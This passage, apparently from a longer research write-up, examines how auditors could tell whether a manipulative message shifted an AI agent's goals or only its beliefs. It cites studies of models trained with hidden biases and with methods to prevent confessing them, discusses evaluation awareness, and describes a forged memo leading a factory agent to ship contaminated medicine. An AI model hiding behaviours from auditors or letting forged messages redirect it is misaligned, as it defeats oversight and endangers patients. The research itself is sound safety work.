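The tools that read or edit activations helped the investigator most on models trained with documents and the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions, raising its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they made the investigator slightly worse. In one case, the investigator exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, raised this to 8 of 16. Automatically written texts, which don't require examining the model's internals, raised it to 15 of 16.

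Some of the weakness lies in the investigator model, which often had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A stronger one might do better. A tool can also look bad because training damaged the model it was tested on. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 small models with harmless quirks, using a tool that translates intermediate activations into words. The tool recovered a quirk better when training had done less damage to the model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

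Correctly guessing the hidden behaviour still doesn't show whether it comes from a goal or a belief. A target that learned from documents may want to advance Russia's interests, or it may believe that PRISM-4 favours Russia and want only to act as PRISM-4 would. *AuditBench* counts both as the same hidden behaviour. An auditor could tell them apart by convincing the model that the evaluations in those documents were fraudulent and that PRISM-4 is impartial. If the bias then disappeared, it had depended on a belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also changes a model's behaviour by teaching it facts. It uses 11 invented facts, with 75 types of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, and chooses the facts so that a model that believes them will start writing a particular marker.

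All these audits also look for something that training put into the weights. A message that shifts an agent's goals doesn't change the weights, so the audits' success rates don't apply to this kind of shift. An auditor would have to compare the activations of copies of the agent that did and didn't read the message, and would need a rule for deciding whether the part that changed was a belief or a goal.

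### A functional test

One approach is to classify a part of the network by what it does. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define beliefs and desires in this way, but *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't say whether an AI agent has them until someone specifies the role that each must play. For telling a belief shift from a goal shift, these roles would do:

- A component acts as a belief if evidence moves it whatever is at stake, and if many different tasks draw on it.
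- A component acts as a goal if it ranks outcomes and stays put when the evidence changes.

A component here is anything the auditor can read and overwrite, from a single neuron to a direction spread over many layers. Here is how the test would work on the agent that ships medicine.

1. Find two candidates. Train one probe on batches whose risk of contamination the auditor controls, and another on the agent's choices between outcomes at stated odds.
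2. Change the evidence and keep the stakes. Show some copies laboratory records with 10% of batches contaminated, and others records with 30%. The belief candidate should rise. The goal candidate shouldn't move.
3. Change the stakes and keep the evidence. Tell some copies that the batch is going to patients, and others that it is going to an incinerator after a test of the packaging machine. The belief candidate should give the same reading in both groups.
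4. Record both candidates in copies that have read the persuasive message. Write these values, one at a time, into copies that haven't, and give those copies several tasks. As a control, make a random change of the same size in other copies.

If the candidates are what they seem, and the values recorded in the fourth step are those of the belief shift and the goal shift in the original example, the tasks should give the following results.

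| Edit | Its own batch | Predicted failures in the next 100 batches from its line | Batch from another line with a known 12% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ships | 10 | Ships |
| Belief component set to 30% | Holds | 30 | Ships |
| Goal component set to the shifted values | Holds | 10 | Holds |

The auditor can also take a copy of the agent that has read the message and restore one component to its earlier value. If restoring the belief component alone makes the agent ship again, and restoring the goal component has no effect, the message changed the agent's behavior by changing its belief.

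Real results would probably be messier. A component might respond to both evidence and stakes, and overwriting it might change every choice. The overall score for shipping would behave this way, so the auditor should look for the components that feed into it. Or an edit might change the decision about the batch but not the prediction about the next 100. The agent would then be keeping separate estimates for separate tasks, much as the model with the inverse cube law seemed to, and no single number would represent its belief.

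A component might also respond to evidence only when the conclusion suits the task, as Mythos 5's judgment of whether its target was real seemed to. If the factory agent had a shipping quota to meet and its contamination reading stayed low despite bad laboratory results, the reading would fail the condition "whatever is at stake". The fault would lie in how the agent forms its beliefs, which is part of the planner. If a probe reads the risk accurately but overwriting what it reads has no more effect than the random change, as with Okcu and colleagues' steering, the auditor hasn't found a component to classify.

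### Networks with no separate parts

The test assumes there are components to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may contain nothing that represents them. Each one may result from its search through possible moves. An agent's concern for patients could likewise be a real pattern in its choices without being stored anywhere. The grid experiment, where patching worked only when applied to all layers at once, suggests that even simple facts about position can be hard to isolate. Developers could avoid the problem by building an agent with a separate goal component, but most current agents don't have one.

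So a null result is no reassurance. An auditor who finds no goal component that moved may just have failed to find the goal.

### Goals written as probabilities

The auditor still needs the functional test because goals can be written as probabilities as well as utilities, so mathematical form doesn't separate them from beliefs. Levine explains that in active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is written as a probability distribution *g* over what the agent would like to observe. An outcome's surprise is −log *g*, and the agent prefers actions with low expected surprise. In his example, a creature puts on a coat because its *g* gives almost all the probability to a normal body temperature, which makes being cold surprising.

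The factory agent's goal can take this form as well. In units of ten, a clean shipment is worth 1, holding 0 and a contaminated shipment −4. Raising *e* to each of these powers and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives

*g*(clean shipment) ≈ 73%, *g*(held) ≈ 27%, *g*(contaminated shipment) ≈ 0.5%

The surprises are about 0.32, 1.32 and 5.32. With a 10% chance of contamination, shipping has an expected surprise of 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 5.32 = 0.82. Holding has a higher expected surprise, 1.32, so the agent ships. With a 30% chance, the expected surprise of shipping rises to 1.82, so the agent holds. These are the same choices as before, and the gaps are one-tenth as large.

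An auditor who decoded "0.5% contaminated shipments" from this agent could easily mistake it for a reckless belief about safety. The functional test would correctly classify it as a goal, because laboratory records that raise the estimate of contamination from 10% to 30% do not change *g*. But the full theory adds a second term to an action's score, which rewards the agent for what it expects to learn. That reward is a preference, but evidence changes its size because it depends on how uncertain the agent is. This part of what the agent values would therefore fail the test for a goal, even though the agent's designer could point to the line of code that implements it.

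### What stays open with full access

Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. If several attributions predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. Their example is a man who says he left his keycard at home. Even full access to his brain might not settle whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere flat.

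Activations aren't labeled as beliefs or goals, so a change inside the network can also be explained as a change in either probability or utility. Suppose the message moved only the component that passed the test for a belief. A critic can say that this component represents how much the contaminated case matters to the agent, and so the goal shifted. No measurement rules this out, but the critic must also assume that laboratory records change how much the agent cares, and that some later step converts the caring back into a frequency whenever the agent makes a prediction.

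An explanation of an agent's goals and beliefs is much harder to construct when it must fit the effects of edits to the model as well as the agent's choices. Every edit creates an agent with a slightly different policy, and the explanation has to give each component one role that works for all of these agents. The degenerate pairs of planner and reward fit any single policy, but they don't predict what an edit will do. Internal structure therefore narrows the identified set, which is the range of goals and beliefs that still fit the data and the stated assumptions.

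The medicine batch shows how much such evidence can narrow the possibilities. Holding the batch is still worth 0, and the original scale still applies. After the belief shift, the agent's choices determine only the products of probability and worth, which are 0.7 × 10 = 7 for a clean shipment and 0.3 × (−40) = −12 for a contaminated one. Any probability of contamination between 0 and 1 fits if the worths are adjusted to match. A stated forecast of 30 failures in 100 wouldn't help by itself, since a model's forecasts may be unrelated to its decisions. But if the edits show that the forecast and the decision draw on the same component, and the reading from that component is accurate to within five percentage points, the probability lies between 25% and 35%. The worth of a contaminated shipment is then between −48 and −34, and the worth of a clean one is between 9.3 and 10.8. The unchanged goal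 fits within those limits, but the shifted goal does not, because it values a contaminated shipment at −120.

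## Whether a bound on goal shift can be defined

A regulator that has to approve the factory agent would like a guarantee that covers messages nobody has written yet. The obvious candidate is a number ε such that no permitted input ever moves the agent's goal by more than ε. In symbols, for every history *h* and every permitted message *m*,

d(G(*h*), G(*h* + *m*)) ≤ ε

Here G(*h*) is the goal one attributes to the agent after history *h*, *h* + *m* is the same history with the message added, and d is a distance between goals. The formula has no definite meaning until someone supplies four things:

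- **A rule G** that attributes exactly one goal to the agent after each history.
- **A goal metric d**, meaning a measure of distance that gives zero to goals differing only in ways that never affect choice. Otherwise, doubling all the agent's utilities would count as a goal shift.
- **A class of inputs.** "All text" would include the operator's real instructions as well as forged ones.
- **A class of environments** in which to compare the goals, since two goals can lead to the same choices in one factory and to opposite choices in another.

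A bound that must hold for a whole class of inputs is hard to test. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 permitted messages at random, and none of them moves the goal by more than ε. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one message in a thousand would move it by more than ε. This gives some protection against accidents but very little against a forger, who needs only one such message and will search for it.

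### Where to cut the history

A model with fixed weights has a single policy, which covers histories with and without the message. If goals may depend on history, one unchanging goal will fit this policy. The crudest example is the greedy pair from Armstrong and Mindermann. A more natural one is "contaminated shipments are worth −40 until I have read about the hospital ward, and −120 from then on". Under a rule G that allows such goals, every model with fixed weights satisfies the bound with ε = 0.

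To compare the agent's goals before and after the message, the auditor has to split the history at the message and attribute a goal to the agent on each side. But the futures open to the agent before the message include those in which it reads the message, so a goal fitted to all of them would already have to explain what the agent does afterward. The auditor must therefore fit the earlier goal only to futures without such messages, and must also exclude goals that refer to what the agent has read. This second restriction also rules out ordinary goals that depend on the agent's history, such as keeping promises. An agent with that goal will act differently after promising a delivery, but nobody would say that making the promise changed its values.

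Where the auditor makes the cut also matters. The operator's instructions are part of the starting point if the cut comes after the system prompt, but if it comes before, they may count as the agent's biggest goal shift. If the limit applies to each message separately, small shifts can add up. A limit of 0.1 per message allows a total shift of 1 after ten messages, so the regulator needs to limit the total shift from everything the agent reads after the inspection.

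### Distances between goals

Researchers developed goal metrics to check whether a reward function learned from data is close to the intended one. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions can be numerically far apart yet rank all policies in the same order, or numerically very close yet rank them in opposite orders.

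Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It takes two steps. The first removes any potential-based shaping, the bonuses for entering a state that the agent repays on leaving it:

C(R)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γR(*s′*, A, S′) − R(*s*, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where γ is the discount factor and E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen mix of situations, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This runs from 0 to 1. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, it ignores scale, constant shifts and shaping, none of which affects the best policy.

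In the medicine example, we can treat each batch as a separate decision, so that γ is 0, and use the batch's condition as the state. The first step then subtracts the average of shipping and holding in each state. After this step, the original goal gives shipping +5 in the clean state and −20 in the contaminated one, while the shifted goal gives it about +3.9 and −60. Under both goals, holding has the same values with the opposite sign. If the coverage distribution gives the two states equal weight, ρ is about 0.98 and the distance is 0.09. If it contains nine clean batches for every contaminated one, ρ is about 0.90 and the distance is 0.22. With ε set at 0.1, the same goal shift therefore passes under equal weighting but fails under the nine-to-one weighting.

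A small EPIC distance does limit the damage. Suppose an agent pursues reward function B perfectly. Gleave and colleagues prove that, measured by reward function A, it loses at most

16K‖R_A‖ / (1 − γ) × the EPIC distance

where ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of A's rewards and K is larger the more the coverage distribution neglects situations that the agents actually reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 160 before K and the size of the rewards come in. The calculation of the distance doesn't use transition probabilities, so it can apply to environments nobody has tested. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues also show that two reward functions can be at an EPIC distance above 0 and still rank all policies identically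 in every environment.

Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), compares goals within a given environment. One version begins with

c(R)(*s*, *a*) = E[R(*s*, *a*, S′) − V(*s*) + γV(S′)]

where E averages over the next states S′ that the action may lead to, and V is the total reward expected under some fixed policy. This removes shaping, along with any differences that cancel out on average over the next state. The adjusted reward functions are then rescaled to the same size and compared. The distance Skalse and Abate used belongs to this family, and every member is 0 for the same pairs of goals, those that rank all policies in the same order. STARC distances limit the worst-case loss from both sides, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Any other distance that does this agrees with STARC up to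 constant factors.

STARC averages over next states using transition probabilities, and the message may have changed the agent's beliefs about those probabilities, so STARC does not settle the choice of metric. Suppose the agent can only ship or hold, and contamination comes to light after shipping. The distance between the original and shifted goals then depends on the probability of contamination the auditor uses.

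| Chance of contamination | Shipping under the original goal | Shipping under the shifted goal | STARC distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | +8.5 | +3.9 | 0 |
| 10% | +5 | −5 | 1 |
| 30% | −5 | −30.6 | 0 |

An auditor will find that the agent's goal has reversed if they use its old belief, but will find no difference if they use the new belief from the rival explanation. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this dependence a meaningful limitation, because one can use the probabilities of the environment where the reward function will be applied. That is a good answer for a learned reward function, but an auditor who wants a guarantee for future factories has no single environment to use.

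Taking the largest distance over a class of environments doesn't help much, because the maximum can be 1 even for a tiny shift. If a message lowers the agent's break-even point only from 20% to 19%, the old and new goals still favour opposite choices at a contamination risk of 19.5%. The class also has to be specified. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that its environment has changed, but the observer doesn't know how the agent will interpret the change, the agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

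Estimates of the distance can also be badly off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it as about 0.90, when the true distance was 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite reward function was 1.71. They suggest that the method turns all noise into extra distance. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, which was enough for their purpose, but an auditor with a fixed ε would have reported a large goal shift where there was none.

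### What behaviour fixes

The medicine batch allows a simpler measure. Let the relative weight be how much outcomes in the contaminated state count compared with outcomes in the clean state, with the original goal set at 1. Bets reveal only the product of this weight and the odds of contamination, because probability can be exchanged for utility. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. For the message about the hospital ward,

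change in log-odds of contamination + change in log relative weight = 1.35

The 1.35 is the natural logarithm of 3.86. The odds rise by a factor of 3.86 when the belief goes from 10% to 30%, and the goal shift's two multipliers, 3 and 7/9, have the same ratio. Many other ways of splitting the change between beliefs and goals fit the agent's choices equally well.

| New belief | Change in log-odds | Change in log relative weight | New relative weight |
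| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.60 | −1.25 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.35 | 3.86 |
| 1% | −2.40 | 3.75 | 42 |

The goal shift can be zero, or arbitrarily large if the new belief is close enough to zero. It can even be negative, as in the top row, where the agent cares less about contaminated batches than before and holds this one only because it now thinks contamination is much more likely. So no ε bounds the goal shift across all the explanations that fit. Even the figure of 1.35 assumes that the auditor has seen many bets. A single held batch shows only that the sum is at least 0.81, which is enough to move the agent from odds of 1 to 9 to its break-even point of 1 to 4.

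The relative weight also covers only shifts that rescale a whole state. If the message changes how the agent ranks outcomes within a state, the auditor has to measure that change separately, and can do so from the agent's choices alone.

### A range for the belief gives a range for the goal

Suppose the old belief was 10% and tests place the new one between 25% and 30%. The log-odds then rose by between 1.10 and 1.35, which leaves between 0 and 0.25 of the total change to be explained by a goal shift. Outcomes in the contaminated state therefore count at most 29% more than before, and the agent's break-even point has fallen from 20% to no lower than about 16%. The auditor can rule out a goal shift that explains the whole change, because it would have lowered the break-even point to 6%.

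The auditor also needs to measure the old belief. If the auditor knows only that it was between 8% and 12%, the goal term could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.46. If the auditor measures an agent twice with that precision, and neither its choices nor its belief has changed, the goal term could still be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.45, so such tests can't certify an ε below 0.45 even for an agent that has read nothing. Comparing copies improves on this only if the auditor can justify assuming that the errors before and after the message are related.

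Beliefs about rare events are the hardest to measure precisely enough. A 0.1% and a 0.2% chance of contamination differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but by 0.69 in log-odds. An auditor who can't tell those two beliefs apart can't say whether the agent's concern for contaminated batches has halved. The range of possible goal shifts is therefore likely to be widest for rare disasters, where a regulator would most want it to be narrow.

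### Five bounds an auditor could state

The belief range leads to one kind of bound, but others are possible. They limit different things and rest on different assumptions.

| Bound on | What must stay within the limit | What the auditor assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour alone | The change in the agent's choices | The tests cover the situations that matter |
| The identified set | The largest distance between a goal that fits before and one that fits after | The belief tests are sound, and the list of possible goals is complete |
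| Choices with the facts stipulated | The change in choices when the agent knows all the relevant facts | The agent accepts those facts, and none is missing |
| A protected goal component | The change in a stored goal that inputs can't edit | The stored goal is what drives the agent's choices |
| A posterior | The probability that the goal shift exceeds a given size | A declared prior over goals, beliefs and planners |

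A bound on behaviour alone is the easiest to check, but a strict one would stop the agent from responding to genuine evidence. The agent could also stay within the bound while its goal changed a lot. Suppose a message raises the agent's belief that its own batch is contaminated from 10% to 30%, and also cuts the relative weight it gives to avoiding contamination to 0.26. The two changes cancel, so the agent makes the same choices about that batch as before, but it will now ship a batch with a known contamination risk of up to 49%.

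Skalse and Abate measure the size of an identified set by its diameter, the largest distance between any two reward functions in it. For a goal shift, the auditor needs the largest distance between a goal in the earlier set and a goal in the later one, which was 0.25 in the example above. This bound includes the auditor's uncertainty, but it may be too wide to be useful. If the assumptions conflict with the data, no pair fits and the set is empty. The auditor must then report that the test failed, because any limit holds trivially for an empty set.

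The range can still be useful under weaker assumptions. In the medical AI example with two treatments, Bellot and colleagues calculated the worst-case gain from choosing each treatment over the other, on a scale where −1 means the observer knows nothing.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's goal is known and its beliefs about training are exact | −0.4 | −0.8 |
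| Those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of recovery, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing links the AI's goal to recorded recoveries | −1 | −1 |

The range widens gradually here, and disappears only when nothing connects the assigned goal to the actual one. But this case is a single decision with a few variables. Skalse and Abate showed that in longer sequences of actions, even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can make the inferred goal very wrong.

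Stipulating the facts, as in the tests with known odds, removes the need to measure beliefs. If the agent's break-even point stays between 16% and 25%, the change in log relative weight is at most 0.29. But the agent may not believe the stipulated risk. Suppose its goal hasn't changed, but it estimates the risk at 30% and averages that with the 12% in the auditor's records. It then treats the risk as 21% and holds, so the auditor reports a goal shift that didn't happen.

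Models do doubt such set-ups. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether system prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, looked like prompts they would see in real use. The larger, newer models generally said most of them did not. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said an AI safety researcher had. A scenario in which exactly 12% of a factory's batches are contaminated, with a full list of everything relevant, could look just as artificial.

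A protected goal component would make the bound true by construction, because the developer stores the values +10, −40 and 0 where no message can overwrite them, so the stored goal never changes. The developer must still show that the rest of the agent uses those values and nothing else. If a later step multiplies the −40 by three whenever the context contains photographs of a hospital ward, the agent behaves as if its goal had shifted.

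A posterior gives probabilities instead of a worst case. The auditor declares a prior over combinations of goals, beliefs and planners, then updates it on the agent's choices. Suppose that under the prior the two terms of the sum are independent, each with a normal distribution centred on 0. If both have a standard deviation of 1, then after seeing the sum of 1.35 the auditor expects a goal shift of about 0.68 and gives an 82% probability to a shift larger than 0.25 in either direction. A second auditor, who thinks goals are stable, might give the goal term a standard deviation of only 0.1. The expected shift is then 0.01 and the probability is about 1%. More bets of the same kind won't resolve this disagreement, since both auditors already accept the 1.35. A general preference for simple explanations doesn't resolve it either, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Declaring the prior does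 let critics see exactly which assumption they reject.

### An agent that does what its principal wants

Now suppose the agent's only goal is to do what its principal wants. Doing so is worth +10 and doing the opposite is worth −10. The agent is 95% sure that the principal wants the batch shipped, so shipping has an expected value of +9. A forged memo then lowers its confidence to 20%, which reduces the expected value to −6, so the agent holds the batch.

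A bound based on behaviour alone measures a large change, and it would measure the same change if the memo were genuine. The identified set, meaning the goal shifts consistent with the observed behaviour, depends on which states the auditor has listed. If the only states are "clean" and "contaminated", the agent's preference reverses within each one, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the goal must have shifted. Including the principal's wishes in the state makes the behaviour consistent with no goal shift. To calculate a posterior, the auditor would need a prior probability that the agent is obeying someone rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

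The other two bounds correctly give zero, but this shouldn't reassure the regulator. Once the auditor stipulates what the principal wants, the agent does it both before and after the memo. A protected component containing "do what the principal wants" also stays the same. The agent will still ship contaminated medicine to patients whenever it believes the principal wants it to. For such an agent, the regulator needs one limit on how far an unverified message can change the agent's beliefs about who its principal is and what they want, and another on what the agent will do even when an order is genuine.

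### When a belief changes what the goal refers to

Suppose instead that the agent's goal is to avoid harming patients, and half the people who will receive the medicine are in a drug trial. A message argues that people in a trial are "research subjects", not "patients". The agent accepts this and stops counting harm to them. It now values a contaminated shipment at −20 instead of −40, so it ships even when it knows the risk of contamination is as high as 33%.

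If the auditor describes outcomes as "patients harmed", the agent values each harmed patient as before, and only its belief about who is a patient has changed. If the auditor instead describes them as "people made ill", the agent has stopped caring about half of those people, and the log relative weight has fallen by 0.69. The fine-tuning experiment that taught a model that some AIs are moral persons raised the same difficulty.

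A protected component would not reveal this change, because it still stores the word "patients". Behaviour alone would show that the agent takes more risks but not why. The identified set and the posterior both depend on how the auditor describes the outcomes. Stipulated facts work best here, provided they avoid the disputed word. The auditor can tell the agent how many people a contaminated batch would make ill and how many of them are in the trial, then check whether its break-even point has moved.

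This also distinguishes the case from an ordinary mistake. If the message had falsely claimed that half the doses were going to a test of the packaging machine, correcting the claim would restore the agent's earlier choices. But the agent that no longer counts trial participants already knows where every dose is going, so it has no false belief to correct.

The regulator therefore has to choose terms for describing outcomes and keep them fixed. "People made ill" is harder to reinterpret than "patients harmed", but a clever message could still cast doubt on what counts as "people" or "ill", so any bound holds only relative to the chosen terms.

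### Whether there is a fact to bound

None of the five bounds establishes whether the agent has a goal that could shift. On the formalist view, goals and beliefs only represent choices, so nothing determines how the 1.35 divides between them. Tsakas describes economists who treat state-independent utility as a convenient normalisation that separates tastes from probabilities, which need not match anyone's actual beliefs. Under that convention, the goal term is zero for every message that only rescales a state. Because that zero follows from the convention, a regulator who accepted it as a guarantee would learn nothing about the agent.

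A formalist can still set limits on preference reversals within a fully described state, since no fixed utility function fits such reversals. The formalist can also use the proxy method. Tsakas assumes that actual beliefs exist, but notes that his analysis also works if a belief is only a parameter in a model of choice. The auditor then has to represent a wider range of bets, including bets on whether the inspector guessed. The assumption that the agent has no stake in the proxy becomes another convention, but it is easier to defend than state-independent utility.

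Smith and colleagues treat goals and beliefs as interpretations of an agent, and an interpretation is better if it predicts more of what the agent does. Bellot and colleagues likewise describe an agent as acting "as if" it had a model of the world, without claiming that the model exists inside it. On this view, a goal shift of "between 0 and 0.25" could be a complete answer if no further test would narrow the range. This view fits an auditor's work most closely because it counts the results of new tests and of edits to the AI model as further things to predict.

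A language model's actions are harder to interpret than an animal's. Smith and colleagues argue that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and work out from its actions what it believes. Nobody has an equally reliable list of what language models want, and the models' beliefs change easily with context, so an auditor often knows only the actions.

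Realists hold that goals and beliefs are inner states. On the strict version that Smith and colleagues call representationalist, an agent has a belief only if some internal structure represents what it believes. If the same is true of goals, a goal shift is a change in such a structure, with a definite size even if nobody can measure it. The naive bound could then be true without anyone being able to prove it.

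The structure the realist needs may not exist. Smith and colleagues give the example of a program that is just an enormous table of stored responses. Such a program could respond like an agent that protects patients until a certain message arrives and then stops caring about them. A strict realist would say that the program's goal can't have shifted because it never had one, but the contaminated batch would still leave the factory. A regulator who takes this view would therefore still need a limit on what the system does when the facts are stipulated, whether or not it has a goal.
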